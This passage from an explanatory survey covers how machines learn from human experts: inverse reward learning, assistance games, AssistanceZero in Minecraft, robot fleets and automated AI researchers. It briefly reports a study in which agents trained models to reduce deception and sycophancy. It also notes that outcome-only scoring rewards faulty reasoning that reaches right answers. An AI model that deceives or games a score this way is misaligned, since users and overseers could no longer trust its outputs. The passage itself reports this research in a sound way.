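The robot car considered only two possible goals for the expert, speed and safety. Suppose she takes route C because its surface is smooth and her passenger has a back injury. One demonstration makes the robot 88% sure that her goal is safety. After five, the odds are $e^{10}$ to 1, or about 22,000 to 1, so more evidence has made the robot more confident of the wrong answer. If the safest route on the next map is full of potholes, the robot will still take it.

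The taxi model could make the same kind of error. Its features described road types, speeds, lanes and turns, but not traffic or the time of day. A driver who avoids the motorway only at rush hour would seem to dislike motorways somewhat at all hours. With inverse reinforcement learning, an expert doesn't have to state her goal, but the method still depends on someone's list of features, as does learning from pushes on a robot arm. A tutor may respond to cues that nobody has thought to list.

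Engineers can sometimes detect the omission. If the expert's choices look random under every reward on the list, the best-fitting $\beta$ will be close to zero, which suggests that something is missing. Engineers would not see this sign in the car example, because a concern for safety would explain the demonstrations perfectly.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations rarely fit the standard assumptions exactly, but they leave the effects of this mismatch to later work. Jeon and colleagues warn that a bad enough model of the human could produce a worse reward than a designer would write by hand.

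### Stronger assumptions and more varied situations

One way to address these problems is to build more assumptions into the learner. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that all 25 drivers shared one set of weights, that the weights did not depend on the destination, and that drivers were more likely to take better routes. These assumptions ruled out most of the strange explanations before training began. Researchers cannot check them from the routes alone, but they can argue for them. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that people already share many of the necessary assumptions. The tutor's colleagues, for example, could probably say whether she gave away the answer deliberately.

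Another reply is to watch the expert in more varied situations. On a map where the fastest route is also the safest, the robot's belief stays at 50% for each goal, however many times the expert repeats the demonstration. The robot can tell the two goals apart only if she drives somewhere they conflict.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a general form of this for rewards that are weighted sums of features. If an environment never offers a choice that depends on some difference between features, no amount of teaching there can settle how much that difference matters. In one example, two grids have the same two kinds of cell in different arrangements. Every reward that fits the best behaviour in the first grid also fits the best behaviour in the second, but some rewards that fit the second do not fit the first.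 A robot taught only in the second grid could therefore behave wrongly in the first.

Observing an expert in varied situations can reveal preferences that a single environment hides, including some of those behind the icy shortcut. It cannot distinguish the anti-rational tutor from the rational one, because they behave the same way in every situation.

### Does it help to combine kinds of feedback?

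Jeon and colleagues' model also combines evidence from different acts by multiplying their probabilities, assuming each act depends only on the reward. Demonstrating route C multiplies the odds on safety by about 7.4, and a nudge from A to B with no other option multiplies them by 2.7. Together they bring the odds to about 20 to 1, a probability of 95%. Each kind of feedback can have its own $\beta$, so the learner can rely less on hasty nudges than on careful demonstrations.

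Combining evidence from several sources makes the robot more certain of the expert's goal, but it removes an ambiguity between two possible goals only if at least one source can distinguish them. Skalse and colleagues found that most sources leave similar ambiguities within a single environment.

Noisy comparisons are a partial exception, because how often an expert prefers B to A can show how much better B is. If she prefers B 73% of the time, the gap in reward is one point, but if she always prefers B, the learner can tell only that B is better. In theory, unlimited comparisons of short stretches of behaviour determine the whole reward, except its value for events that cannot happen. But the learner has to know the exact pattern of the expert's errors and ask her the same questions many times.

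The best kind of feedback also depends on how much of it there is. Larian and colleagues compared four kinds in a simulated grid world. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards most and emergency stops least. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them most. One demonstration implies that the expert's path is at least as good as every alternative from the same starting point, while a comparison covers only two paths. But comparisons can rank two bad paths, or paths from different starting points, which a demonstration of the best behaviour never does. Jeon and colleagues had also found demonstrations best when the robot knew little and comparisons best for refining the reward afterwards.

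Larian and colleagues then wrote an algorithm that chooses both where to teach and what feedback to give. They tried it in two simulated worlds, each with 50 layouts that shared the same true reward, and kept ten layouts for testing. They measured regret, which is how much reward the robot loses by acting on what it has learnt instead of the true reward. Their algorithm reached zero or near-zero regret on the unseen layouts, while the same amount of randomly chosen feedback left substantially more regret.

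The algorithm did this with demonstrations plus one other kind of feedback, but also with each kind alone. The experiment therefore shows that choosing the layouts and questions well helps, but provides little evidence that mixing kinds of feedback does.

The results with random feedback show that a weak signal can be useful in the right place. In a world where the robot had to avoid lava, emergency stops worked better than comparisons between paths, because the stops came just before the robot entered the lava, while two randomly chosen paths seldom differed in whether they touched it.

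In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested combinations more directly. They simulated six kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of groups of similar actions, and preferences between such groups. They trained a separate reward model on each kind and used these models to train agents in ten simulated environments, including walking, running and motorway driving. The two kinds based on descriptions generally worked best, although demonstrations did best on a swimming task.

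Averaging the six reward models gave mixed results. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the combination matched the best single model. On Walker2d, a two-legged walking task, it did no better than the single models did on average, and sometimes did worse. Preliminary tests suggested that combining a few well-chosen models worked better than combining all six.

Jeon and colleagues' formula multiplies the evidence from all the feedback to form one shared belief about the reward, whereas averaging reward models lets a poor model make the combined result worse than a good model's alone. Metz and colleagues tried giving less weight to uncertain models, but they suspect that the uncertainty estimates were unreliable.

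Metz and colleagues also found that an agent's performance depended only weakly on how closely its learnt reward matched the true one. On a simulated humanoid, a reward learnt from demonstrations correlated poorly with the true reward but still trained the agent nearly to expert level. Under the theory of ambiguity, very different rewards can lead to the same behaviour, so good performance is poor evidence that a machine has recovered the expert's goal. They did not test the learnt rewards in new environments, where the differences would have mattered most.

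In both studies, software generated the feedback from a reward function the researchers already had, so neither shows how well these methods work with people. People may make hasty corrections, and they may rate options by a different standard from the one they use to choose between them.

### Experts who know they are teaching

People behave differently when they are teaching. A surgeon demonstrating a stitch may slow down and exaggerate the turn of her wrist so that a trainee can see it. A system that models her as operating as well as she can will infer that slow, exaggerated movements are good surgery. If it models her as a teacher instead, it can treat the exaggeration as a sign that the turn of the wrist matters.

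Considering what else a person could have said can change how a robot interprets an instruction. Jeon and colleagues give the example "Do not go into the water". A robot that stands still obeys this literally, but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. A robot that takes this into account will keep moving and avoid the water. The same reasoning applies to interventions. A supervisor who switches a robot off when she could have nudged it probably thought a small adjustment would not be enough.

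A good teacher also chooses her examples. To show a robot that she cares about safety, she would pick a map where the safe route is slow. Larian and colleagues' algorithm chooses examples systematically, but it requires the exact weight of every feature in the true reward. An expert whose standards are partly tacit does not know those weights, and she may be unable to design a case that separates two possible goals, even if she would know at once what to do when it came up.

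## What would it take to learn from an expert during shared work?

An expert who cannot design a revealing case may still come across one during her normal work. A machine working beside her can watch what she does, ask her a question, wait for her to go first, or try something and see whether she objects. To choose well among these options, it needs a way to compare their value.

### A game in which only one player knows the goal

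An assistance game is a formal model in which human and machine share one reward function that only the human knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it roughly as follows. Chance picks a starting situation $s_1$ and a goal $\theta$ from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees $\theta$. At each step $t$ the human takes an action $a_t^H$ and the machine an action $a_t^R$. Each sees what the other did, and both receive the same reward. Together they try to maximise

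$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; \theta)\right],$$

where $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are their policies and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The machine's policy can depend on everything it has seen so far, but not on $\theta$.

The formula has no separate reward for learning or teaching. The machine benefits from learning about $\theta$, and the human from teaching the machine, only because the machine can then earn more of the shared reward. The value of a question, like that of any other action, therefore depends on how much it raises or lowers the shared reward.

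Suppose the expert has one of two goals, and the machine is 60% confident that it knows which. Acting on the right goal earns 1 point and acting on the wrong one loses 1, so acting at once earns $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ points on average. If asking the expert reveals the goal but takes time worth 0.3 points, asking first earns $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$. At confidence $p$, acting at once earns $2p - 1$ on average, which reaches 0.7 at $p = 0.85$. The machine should therefore ask if it is less than 85% confident and otherwise act.

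These figures assume that the expert can answer. If her goal is partly tacit, her answer may be wrong, and it may be better to watch what she does next:

| What the machine does | Chance of picking the right goal | Cost | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 60% | 0 | 0.2 |
| Asks, and the answer is always right | 100% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Asks, and the answer is right 70% of the time | 70% | 0.3 | 0.1 |
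| Waits for her next move, which shows the right goal 80% of the time | 80% | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The penalty for asking a question has to be realistic. If the reward included no such penalty, asking would never be worse than acting, and a machine trained on it could pester the expert about everything. Cursor's programming agent did something similar when it learnt to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits.

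### Why a teacher may do the job worse on purpose

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show that doing a task as well as possible is not always the best way for an expert to teach. A woman and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and each staple $1 - \theta$. She makes two items first. The robot watches, then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

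Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her own work is worth 1.00, but the robot concludes that she values the two equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own work loses 0.02 points of value, while the robot's gains 4.1.

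The same thing happened in a simulated navigation task. A demonstrator that only maximised its reward went straight to the best area of the map and stayed there, so the robot learnt little about anywhere else. A demonstrator that took the robot's learning into account visited both good areas. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot estimated the reward better after the second kind of demonstration. This teaching helped even though the robot learnt by Ziebart and colleagues' method, which assumes that demonstrators are not teaching.

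Teaching also depended on how reliable the robot assumed the demonstrator to be. A robot that assumed random behaviour learnt nothing from a demonstration. One that assumed perfect behaviour expected many different goals to produce the same path, so the demonstrator could not show it which goal was hers. Teaching worked best when the robot's assumption lay between these extremes.

In both examples a program computed the human's behaviour. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) introduce a much faster way to solve such games that does not require a perfectly rational human. In their larger games, too, the simulated human teaches and the robot interprets her actions as teaching. But a real expert chooses her own behaviour, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program both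 players to follow an agreed plan.

### Building a house with a machine that can't see the plans

Early assistance games had about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces one with more than $10^{400}$. In a simplified version of the building game Minecraft, a person builds a house from a blueprint on her screen. The assistant sees the blocks and her actions but not the blueprint. Either player can move, place a block, break one or do nothing. A correct placement or removal earns a point, and an incorrect one loses a point.

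The assistant can do some of the work while knowing very little about the goal. For example, it can dig out the foundation once the person has outlined it, but decorations are much harder to guess.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The basic version learnt to build almost nothing, probably because an untrained assistant usually places blocks wrongly, so it first learnt to stop placing them. After much tuning, the best PPO assistant built 7% of the house. AssistanceZero, their own algorithm, built 27% with the same simulated partner.

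AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It adapts AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, and works like this:

1. A network looks at the history of the game and predicts which block belongs at each location in the finished house.
2. It also predicts the person's next action, proposes actions for the assistant and estimates how much reward is still to come.
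3. A search procedure tries out sequences of actions in simulation, using these predictions in place of the hidden blueprint and the real person.
4. Training moves the network's proposals towards the actions the search preferred, and corrects its predictions against the real blueprint and what the person did.

If the network gives a particular block a 60% chance of being right, placing it now is worth 0.2 points, as in the earlier example. The search can compare that with the value of doing something safer while the person reveals more of the house.

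The assistant needs many practice games, so Laidlaw and colleagues had to simulate the person too. They recorded 18 games by five people and tried several ways of imitating them. After ten minutes, people playing alone had built 80% of a house on average. A simulated builder trained only to maximise reward had already finished, while a behaviour clone had built 41% and a clone that also planned ahead had built 75%. Assistants trained with the planning clone generally worked best with other simulated builders, and those trained with the reward maximisers did worst.

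They compared the finished assistant with two trained more like today's language models. One predicted what the builder would do next and did it when confident, much like autocomplete. The other started from the same model and then learnt to imitate a human helper. The first two columns of figures come from games with a simulated builder, and the ratings come from 16 people:

| Assistant | Blocks the builder placed or broke | Share of house the assistant built | Average helpfulness rating (out of 5) |
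|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Autocomplete | 240 | 2.3% | – |
| Imitation of a human helper | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Experienced human player | – | – | 4.0 |

Each participant built the same house five times, once for practice and then once under each of four conditions, in random order. Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

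The comparison somewhat favours AssistanceZero, which trained at length in simulation, while imitation had only nine recorded games with a human helper to learn from. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test an assistant trained on people's comparisons because they thought a single move, such as a step to the left, would be too hard to judge in isolation.

The blueprint matters more for the question of expertise, because it showed participants their goal on the screen. They were also not experts passing on a skill. AssistanceZero inferred which house a person was building, but it had learnt how to help beforehand, in games where software had the right answer and could score every block. Training a machine tutor in the same way would require a large collection of teaching goals that software can score, and a human tutor's goals are hard to write down for the same reasons that her skill is tacit.

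Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a version for chatbots, in which one language model plays a user with a written task description and another judges whether the chat accomplished the task. They have not built it. This setup would give the assistant a reason to ask clarifying questions, which the Minecraft assistant could not ask.

### What the game assumes about the expert

The expert in an assistance game doesn't have to be able to state her goal, only to act on it. That makes the model a better fit for tacit knowledge than a questionnaire. The model still assumes a good deal about her:

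- **She knows her goal from the start, and it does not change.** A writer who discovers what her article is about while drafting it has no fixed $\theta$ for the machine to infer.
- **The right goal is among the possibilities the machine considers.** If the learner's list lacks the feature she cares about, more evidence can make it surer of the wrong goal.
- **She has no other private information.** Both players see the same situation, so a tutor who remembers how a pupil behaved last week does not fit unless the machine was there too.
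- **The machine knows roughly how her goal affects her actions.** In AssistanceZero this knowledge came from five people, and the poor results with reward-maximising builders suggest how much depends on it.

The last assumption is the easiest for researchers to improve, by recording more people. It also raises the problem of bad habits again.

### Finding out what to ask

Unlike the machine in the two-goal example, a real learner first has to work out what it is unsure of. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) proposes a way to do this from the demonstrations.

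The robot learns to carry a mug of coffee across a table. Four features matter: how upright the mug is, its height above the table, and its distance from a laptop and from a person. Someone concentrating on keeping the mug upright may pass the laptop at 10 centimetres in one demonstration and 60 in the next. These demonstrations don't show the robot whether she is indifferent to the mug's distance from the laptop or had too much to think about.

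The formula for noisily rational choice uses a single number, $\beta$, for how reliably a person picks the best option. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own. If $\Phi_i(\xi)$ is the value of feature $i$ along path $\xi$ and $\theta_i$ is its weight, then

$$P(\xi \mid \theta) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i \theta_i \Phi_i(\xi)\right).$$

When $\beta_i$ is zero, every value of $\theta_i$ makes the demonstrations equally likely. More demonstrations given with the same lack of attention would not help the robot learn $\theta_i$, so it has to change what the person attends to.

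The procedure has four steps:

1. Measure how much each feature varies across the first demonstrations. Features that the person was controlling should vary little.
2. Compare this with simulated demonstrations in which the feature did or did not matter, since 20 centimetres may be a lot of variation for one feature and normal for another. A language model first removes features unlikely to matter for the task.
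3. Name the feature that was probably neglected ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and request new demonstrations that take it into account.
4. Learn the weights from both sets, relying on the new demonstrations for the named feature and on the old ones for the rest.

The person answers a verbal question with a movement, so they can show how far from a laptop is far enough even if they could not state the distance.

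In simulation, up to five targeted demonstrations generally recovered the reward better than the same number of demonstrations about randomly chosen features. Merker and colleagues then had 12 people guide a real robot arm by hand. The robot asked for demonstrations with no explanation, after showing what it would currently do, or after naming the feature. Naming the feature improved the learnt reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other two requests made it worse by 0.018 and 0.016.

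Much of this gain came from the fourth step. When the robot weighted all demonstrations equally, those given after an explanation also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When it applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. The explanation may therefore have helped mainly by giving the robot information about what the person was attending to. It also changed what people attended to. People who received it mostly reported emphasising the named feature, whereas those who had only watched the robot often misidentified the problem.

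Participants did not find that the explained requests took less work, and only five of the 12 liked them best. Five preferred to see the robot's plan, which gave them something concrete to correct. One participant who preferred no explanation said that knowing what confused the robot made them "think a bit more" about how to convey the correction.

The trial did not test the hardest part of the method, finding the neglected feature in real people's demonstrations, because the researchers told the robot which feature to name. They also told participants all four objectives beforehand. An expert with a tacit standard might vary a feature for good reasons she could not explain. For example, she might keep a full mug further from the laptop than an emptier one. The robot would treat this variation as inattention and ask about distance instead of how full the mug is.

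### How patient is the teacher?

Researchers were asking how to make good use of a teacher's time well before language models. In 2009, Crandall, Goodrich and Lin proposed judging a learning system by its "return on human investment", the ratio of what the machine can do to the human work that went into it (*Encoding Intelligent Agents for Uncertain, Unknown, and Dynamic Tasks*). They also asked who should decide when the human gets involved. Some systems of the time left this to the person, and others requested help when their uncertainty rose too high.

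*Interactive Task Learning* (Laird, Gluck and colleagues, 2017) describes a more ambitious aim. Most learning systems are given a defined task and only have to get better at it. An interactive task learner would also learn the definition, including the goal, the permitted actions and how to tell when the task is finished, from an instructor who talks, points and demonstrates as the work goes on. Their example is chess. A program that receives a list of legal moves from the computer could learn to play well without learning the rules, but it would not know which moves were legal on a real board.

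They wanted the learner to use each instruction at once, keep it for later tasks and avoid questions with obvious answers. The learner should also show the instructor what it already knows, so that she can skip those parts. Because the learner would have to learn from a single example, they thought deep learning and reinforcement learning could not be the core of such a system. Today's language models weaken that argument because they can follow a new instruction immediately by keeping it in their context, but this does not ensure that they will still have it a month later.

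A question is worth much more if the machine remembers the answer. Suppose the machine from the earlier example faces the same uncertainty in ten tasks. Guessing each time is worth 2 points in total, and asking each time is worth 7. Asking once and remembering the answer is worth 9.7, and the expert answers one question instead of ten.

Laird and colleagues give the instructor's limited patience as a reason to ask little, and they warn that even a few seconds of processing could annoy her. This is plausible, but they assume it and did not measure it. Merker and colleagues' workload ratings don't settle the question either, because their participants gave the same number of demonstrations no matter how the robot asked.

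### Listening while talking

All of this depends on what passes between the expert and the machine. A typical chatbot receives nothing until the user has finished a message, and takes in nothing new while it replies. In May 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab announced a model designed to remove these turns. The company's *Interaction Models* claims that turn-taking limits how much of a person's knowledge, intent and judgement can reach a model, and compares it to settling a serious disagreement by email.

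The new model, TML-Interaction-Small, handles sound, video and text in slices of 200 milliseconds. It repeatedly takes in one slice of input and produces one slice of output, and each time it can speak or stay silent. It can therefore interrupt a user who makes a mistake, talk while listening, or react to something it sees even when nobody has spoken.

A model fast enough to do this has little time to reason, so the company split the system into an interaction model and a slower background model. When a request needs longer reasoning or a web search, the interaction model passes the whole conversation to the background model. The interaction model keeps talking to the user and brings in the results as they arrive, at a moment that suits what the user is doing.

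For learning a skill, the most interesting feature of a recording cut into 200-millisecond slices is that it includes silence. It captures a tutor's decision to wait many times a minute, which written questions leave out. A model trained on an expert's lessons in this form could in principle learn when she holds back.

The company compared its model with live voice systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The last column gives the best score among them on each test, including versions that take longer to think:

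| Test | TML-Interaction-Small | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before replying (FD-bench v1) | 0.40 s | 0.57 s |
| Coping with interruptions and background speech (FD-bench v1.5) | 77.8 | 54.3 |
| Completing spoken tasks that need tools (FD-bench v3) | 68.0%, with background model | 58.0% |
| Answering questions about live video (QIVD) | 54.0% | 59.0% |
| Following instructions in spoken conversations (Audio MultiChallenge) | 43.4% | 48.5% |
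| Spoken reasoning problems (BigBench Audio) | 75.7% alone, 96.5% with background model | 96.6% |

The model is clearly better than its rivals at timing, and with the background model it matches their reasoning. Existing tests don't cover everything it can do, so Thinking Machines Lab added some of its own, such as counting press-ups aloud from video or correcting a speaker's pronunciation as she talks. According to the company, other commercial systems stay silent or answer wrongly on the visual tasks.

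These tests measure responsiveness, reasoning and obedience to instructions, but not whether the model gets better at a job by working with an expert. In FD-bench v1.5 the human side is a recording, so it can't react to what the model does or teach it. The claim about the narrow channel may well be right, and it agrees with the other evidence that written questions leave out timing and context. But the company supports it with argument and references to older work on communication and practical knowledge, and reports no experiment on it.

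A wider channel could even make learning harder. Extra inputs can lead a model trained by imitation to rely on the wrong cue, and live video of an expert contains far more potential cues than a car's dashboard does. In a fair test, an experienced tutor would spend equal time teaching one copy of a model live and another through written turns. Both copies would then teach new pupils without her.

### Five requirements

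Taken together, this work suggests that a machine needs five things to learn from an expert while working with her. Parts of all five exist, but mostly in separate systems:

| Requirement | What exists | Who has tried it |
|---|---|---|
| A shared view of the work | The common Minecraft world; live sound and video in interaction models | 16 volunteers building from a blueprint |
| Timely exchange | Interaction models that alternate every 200 milliseconds | Benchmarks, largely with recorded sound and video |
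| A model of the teacher | AssistanceZero's simulated builder; Merker and colleagues' separate estimate of attention to each feature | 16 and 12 volunteers |
| Worthwhile questions | Merker and colleagues' search for neglected features | Simulated teachers; volunteers answered questions that the researchers had chosen |
| Lasting memory of what was taught | CIPHER's stored preferences; OopsieRecover's programs | A simulated user; people operating robots |

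The volunteers in the Minecraft and coffee-mug trials were not specialists teaching a skill they had spent years learning. Professionals do teach machines during real work, as programmers do when they use Cursor's Tab, but mostly by accepting or rejecting the machine's suggestions. Such a machine learns from thousands of people at once, so there is no particular teacher for it to understand.

The five will be hard to combine because lasting memory conflicts with timely exchange. Retraining a network on a correction takes far longer than 200 milliseconds, so a live system has to hold new lessons in its context at first. Sound and video fill that context quickly, and Thinking Machines Lab lists very long sessions as an unsolved problem. The system could save space by writing each lesson down as a sentence, as CIPHER does, but this would lose whatever the expert showed and could not have put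 into words. Keeping the recordings and training on them overnight would preserve more, but the system would then have to work out which moments in a day of video contained the lesson without the expert there to ask.

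## Is the expert still needed when results can be scored?

A machine that learns beside an expert depends on her time and on what she happens to show it. Some researchers think this dependence is unnecessary wherever people can measure success. They argue that if the machine can practise and have its results scored, it will find its own way of doing the job, perhaps a better one than hers. Nobody would then need to extract her knowledge, so it would not matter whether that knowledge is tacit.

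### Learning from the result

Suppose a machine attempts a task and receives an outcome score $y(\tau)$, which is 1 if attempt $\tau$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. Training maximises the chance of success:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[y(\tau)\big].$$

The score does not show which actions caused a success. Training can do without this information by making every action in the successful attempts more probable. In symbols, the direction that raises $J$ fastest is

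$$\nabla J(\theta) = J(\theta)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \;\middle|\; y(\tau) = 1\right].$$

Learning from a yes-or-no score amounts to behaviour cloning on the machine's own successes, because both methods raise the sum of the log-probabilities of the actions being copied. Some of those actions will be useless. But helpful actions appear more often in successes than in failures, so over many attempts they become more likely relative to the useless ones.

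The factor $J(\theta)$ in front of the average is the machine's chance of success. If it never succeeds, this factor is zero and there are no successes to copy.

Language models can learn mathematics and programming in much the same way. The model writes several answers to a question, a program checks each final answer or runs the code, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average, as it does with rubrics. If four of 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question. People supply the questions and the correct answers, but they don't have to write solutions. But checking the final answer also rewards faulty reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer.

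### Go with and without human games

The best-known evidence that a machine can do without experts comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. AlphaGo was first trained by behaviour cloning on records of human games, then improved by playing against itself.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in October 2017, used no human games and started with random moves. Its network looks at a position, gives each move $a$ a probability $p(a)$ and estimates the result, $v$. A search uses these guesses to look ahead, and usually arrives at better move probabilities, $q(a)$. When the game ends with result $z$ (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), training reduces the loss

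$$L = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a q(a) \log p(a),$$

leaving out a small term that keeps the network's numbers from growing too large. The second part is a matching loss again, with the search in place of the human expert.

AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself without human games, won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol after three days of training. After 40 days it was stronger than every earlier version. AlphaGo Zero also differed in design from the version that played Lee, so the 100 games do not isolate the effect of learning from human games. DeepMind made a better comparison by training the same kind of network as AlphaGo Zero's on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves more accurately, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day.

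Go suits this method unusually well. The rules determine who has won, and a computer can easily play millions of games. Every game also has a winner, even when both sides play at random, so the program has successes to learn from at the start. By contrast, a robot arm moving at random will almost never pack a phone into its box.

### The argument for experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that machines should learn mostly from the results of their actions. They object to "human prejudgement", in which an expert approves or rejects an action before anyone has seen its consequences. A machine trained on such judgements cannot discover a strategy that the expert undervalues.

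They would replace these judgements with grounded rewards, which come from what happens in the world. A tutoring system could learn from exam results, and a health assistant from its user's sleep and resting heart rate. People can supply grounded rewards too. Someone who has eaten a cake knows whether it tasted good, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

A recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by interacting with software that checks proofs. Because the software checks every step, it rejects proofs that reach the right conclusion through bad reasoning.

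The objection to prejudgement is a strong one. The matching loss in the tutoring example penalised replies that were probably better than the tutor's, and a rubric can reward only what its writer thought of. But AlphaProof still started from a large collection of expert work, and both it and the Go programs succeeded where the score is exact. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems of this kind did not move from closed problems to open-ended ones. An exam result is grounded in their sense, but a tutor can raise it by drilling pupils on past papers.

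### Ninety-six robots

Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, tested the idea on physical work, using up to 96 two-armed robots that shared one policy per task. Training had three stages:

1. People demonstrated the task, and behaviour cloning adapted an existing robot model to it.
2. Robots attempted the task under supervision, and the model learnt from the operators' corrections by human-gated DAgger.
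3. Robots worked alone. Operators marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene, but gave no more demonstrations or corrections.

In the third stage the model imitated only successful attempts, but the failures determined which parts of them it trained on most. When an attempt failed, the software took up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from shortly before the end, found the ten most similar stretches in successful attempts, and used those more often in training. If robots kept toppling the lid of the phone box, for example, the model trained more on stretches where the lid went on properly. In a test with 16 robots, turning off this search lowered the success rate at phone packaging from 86.7% to 64.2%.

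The table shows success rates over 120 trials on two robots that were not used to collect training data. RLT and RECAP started from the same policy as the third stage did but continued to use human corrections. The last column shows results for six people operating the robots by remote control.

| Task (robots in third stage) | After demonstrations | After corrections | After own successes | RLT | RECAP | People |
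|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers (16) | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 90.8% |
| Folding clothes (16) | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% | 88.3% | 91.7% | 82.5% |
| Phone charging (16) | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% | 75.8% | 82.5% | 71.7% |
| Assembling a stool (32) | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 80.8% | 85.0% | 83.3% |
| Packaging a phone (96) | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% | 85.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
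| Average | 36.3% | 81.0% | 97.3% | 85.0% | 85.8% | 80.7% |

The third stage clearly improved on the corrected policies in every task except flower arranging, where the gain was a single trial. Phone packaging is the most impressive case. The robot has to put a phone, case, manual, cable and charger in their places and close the box, which takes two to three minutes.

The comparison with RLT and RECAP is less informative, because the fleet had far more data. In one working day, 96 robots made 9,834 attempts at phone packaging. RECAP had 458 new attempts at that task, in addition to those from the correction stage. It also went through only one round of improvement, whereas the original method used several. RLT learnt from about 40 attempts on a single robot.

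With smaller fleets, learning from successes alone sometimes made the policy worse. With eight robots, success at phone packaging fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, even though the fleet probably made about 800 attempts. RLT reached 85.0% with 40 attempts. The policy may therefore still learn more per attempt from corrections than from outcome labels, but outcome labels are easier to collect. During the correction stage, going from eight robots to 16 hardly helped with phone packaging and lowered success at stool assembly from 80.0% to 63.3%. Chao Yu and colleagues suggest that the operators may not have been able to supervise so many robots, but they did not test this.

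They also did not test the third stage without the other two. After demonstrations alone, the robots packed the phone in two of 120 trials. At about four minutes per attempt, including the reset, each robot would have succeeded roughly once every four hours. The experts' demonstrations and corrections got the robots to the point where they could learn from practice.

People also decided what counted as success, and their criteria specify much of the method. In the test trials, a robot failed at flower arranging if it moved the vase by more than two centimetres, made no progress for eight seconds or did the steps in the wrong order. The criteria for phone packaging list ten steps and state which arm should push the lid, so a robot that found a better order would have failed. The human operators worked under the same rules, and their success at phone packaging ranged from 25% to 95%. The robots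 did far better than the average operator but only slightly better than the best. The experiment does not compare the robots with people packing phones by hand.

### Automated researchers

Intellectual work can also be scored. Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in an earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, that AI agents outperformed human researchers on an open problem. The agents had to find ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one.

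In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 a wider range of problems: training small open models to stop ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes at a time and saw how each method scored.

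The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method had closed. If the untrained model scored 0.4 out of 1 on a benchmark, raising that to 0.7 closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the results on three to five benchmarks, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%. They also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities, and kept another benchmark hidden to test whether the improvement carried over.

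The agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, and the top method for every behaviour also improved the score on the hidden benchmark. For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted ideas for seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven.

Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Taking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result. If 150 equally good methods had random errors of about five points, the top score would typically be 13 points too high. Anthropic's summary of the study highlights deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. The human figure is the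 average of six ideas. According to the same page, the agents' best method was only 20% ahead of the best human one.

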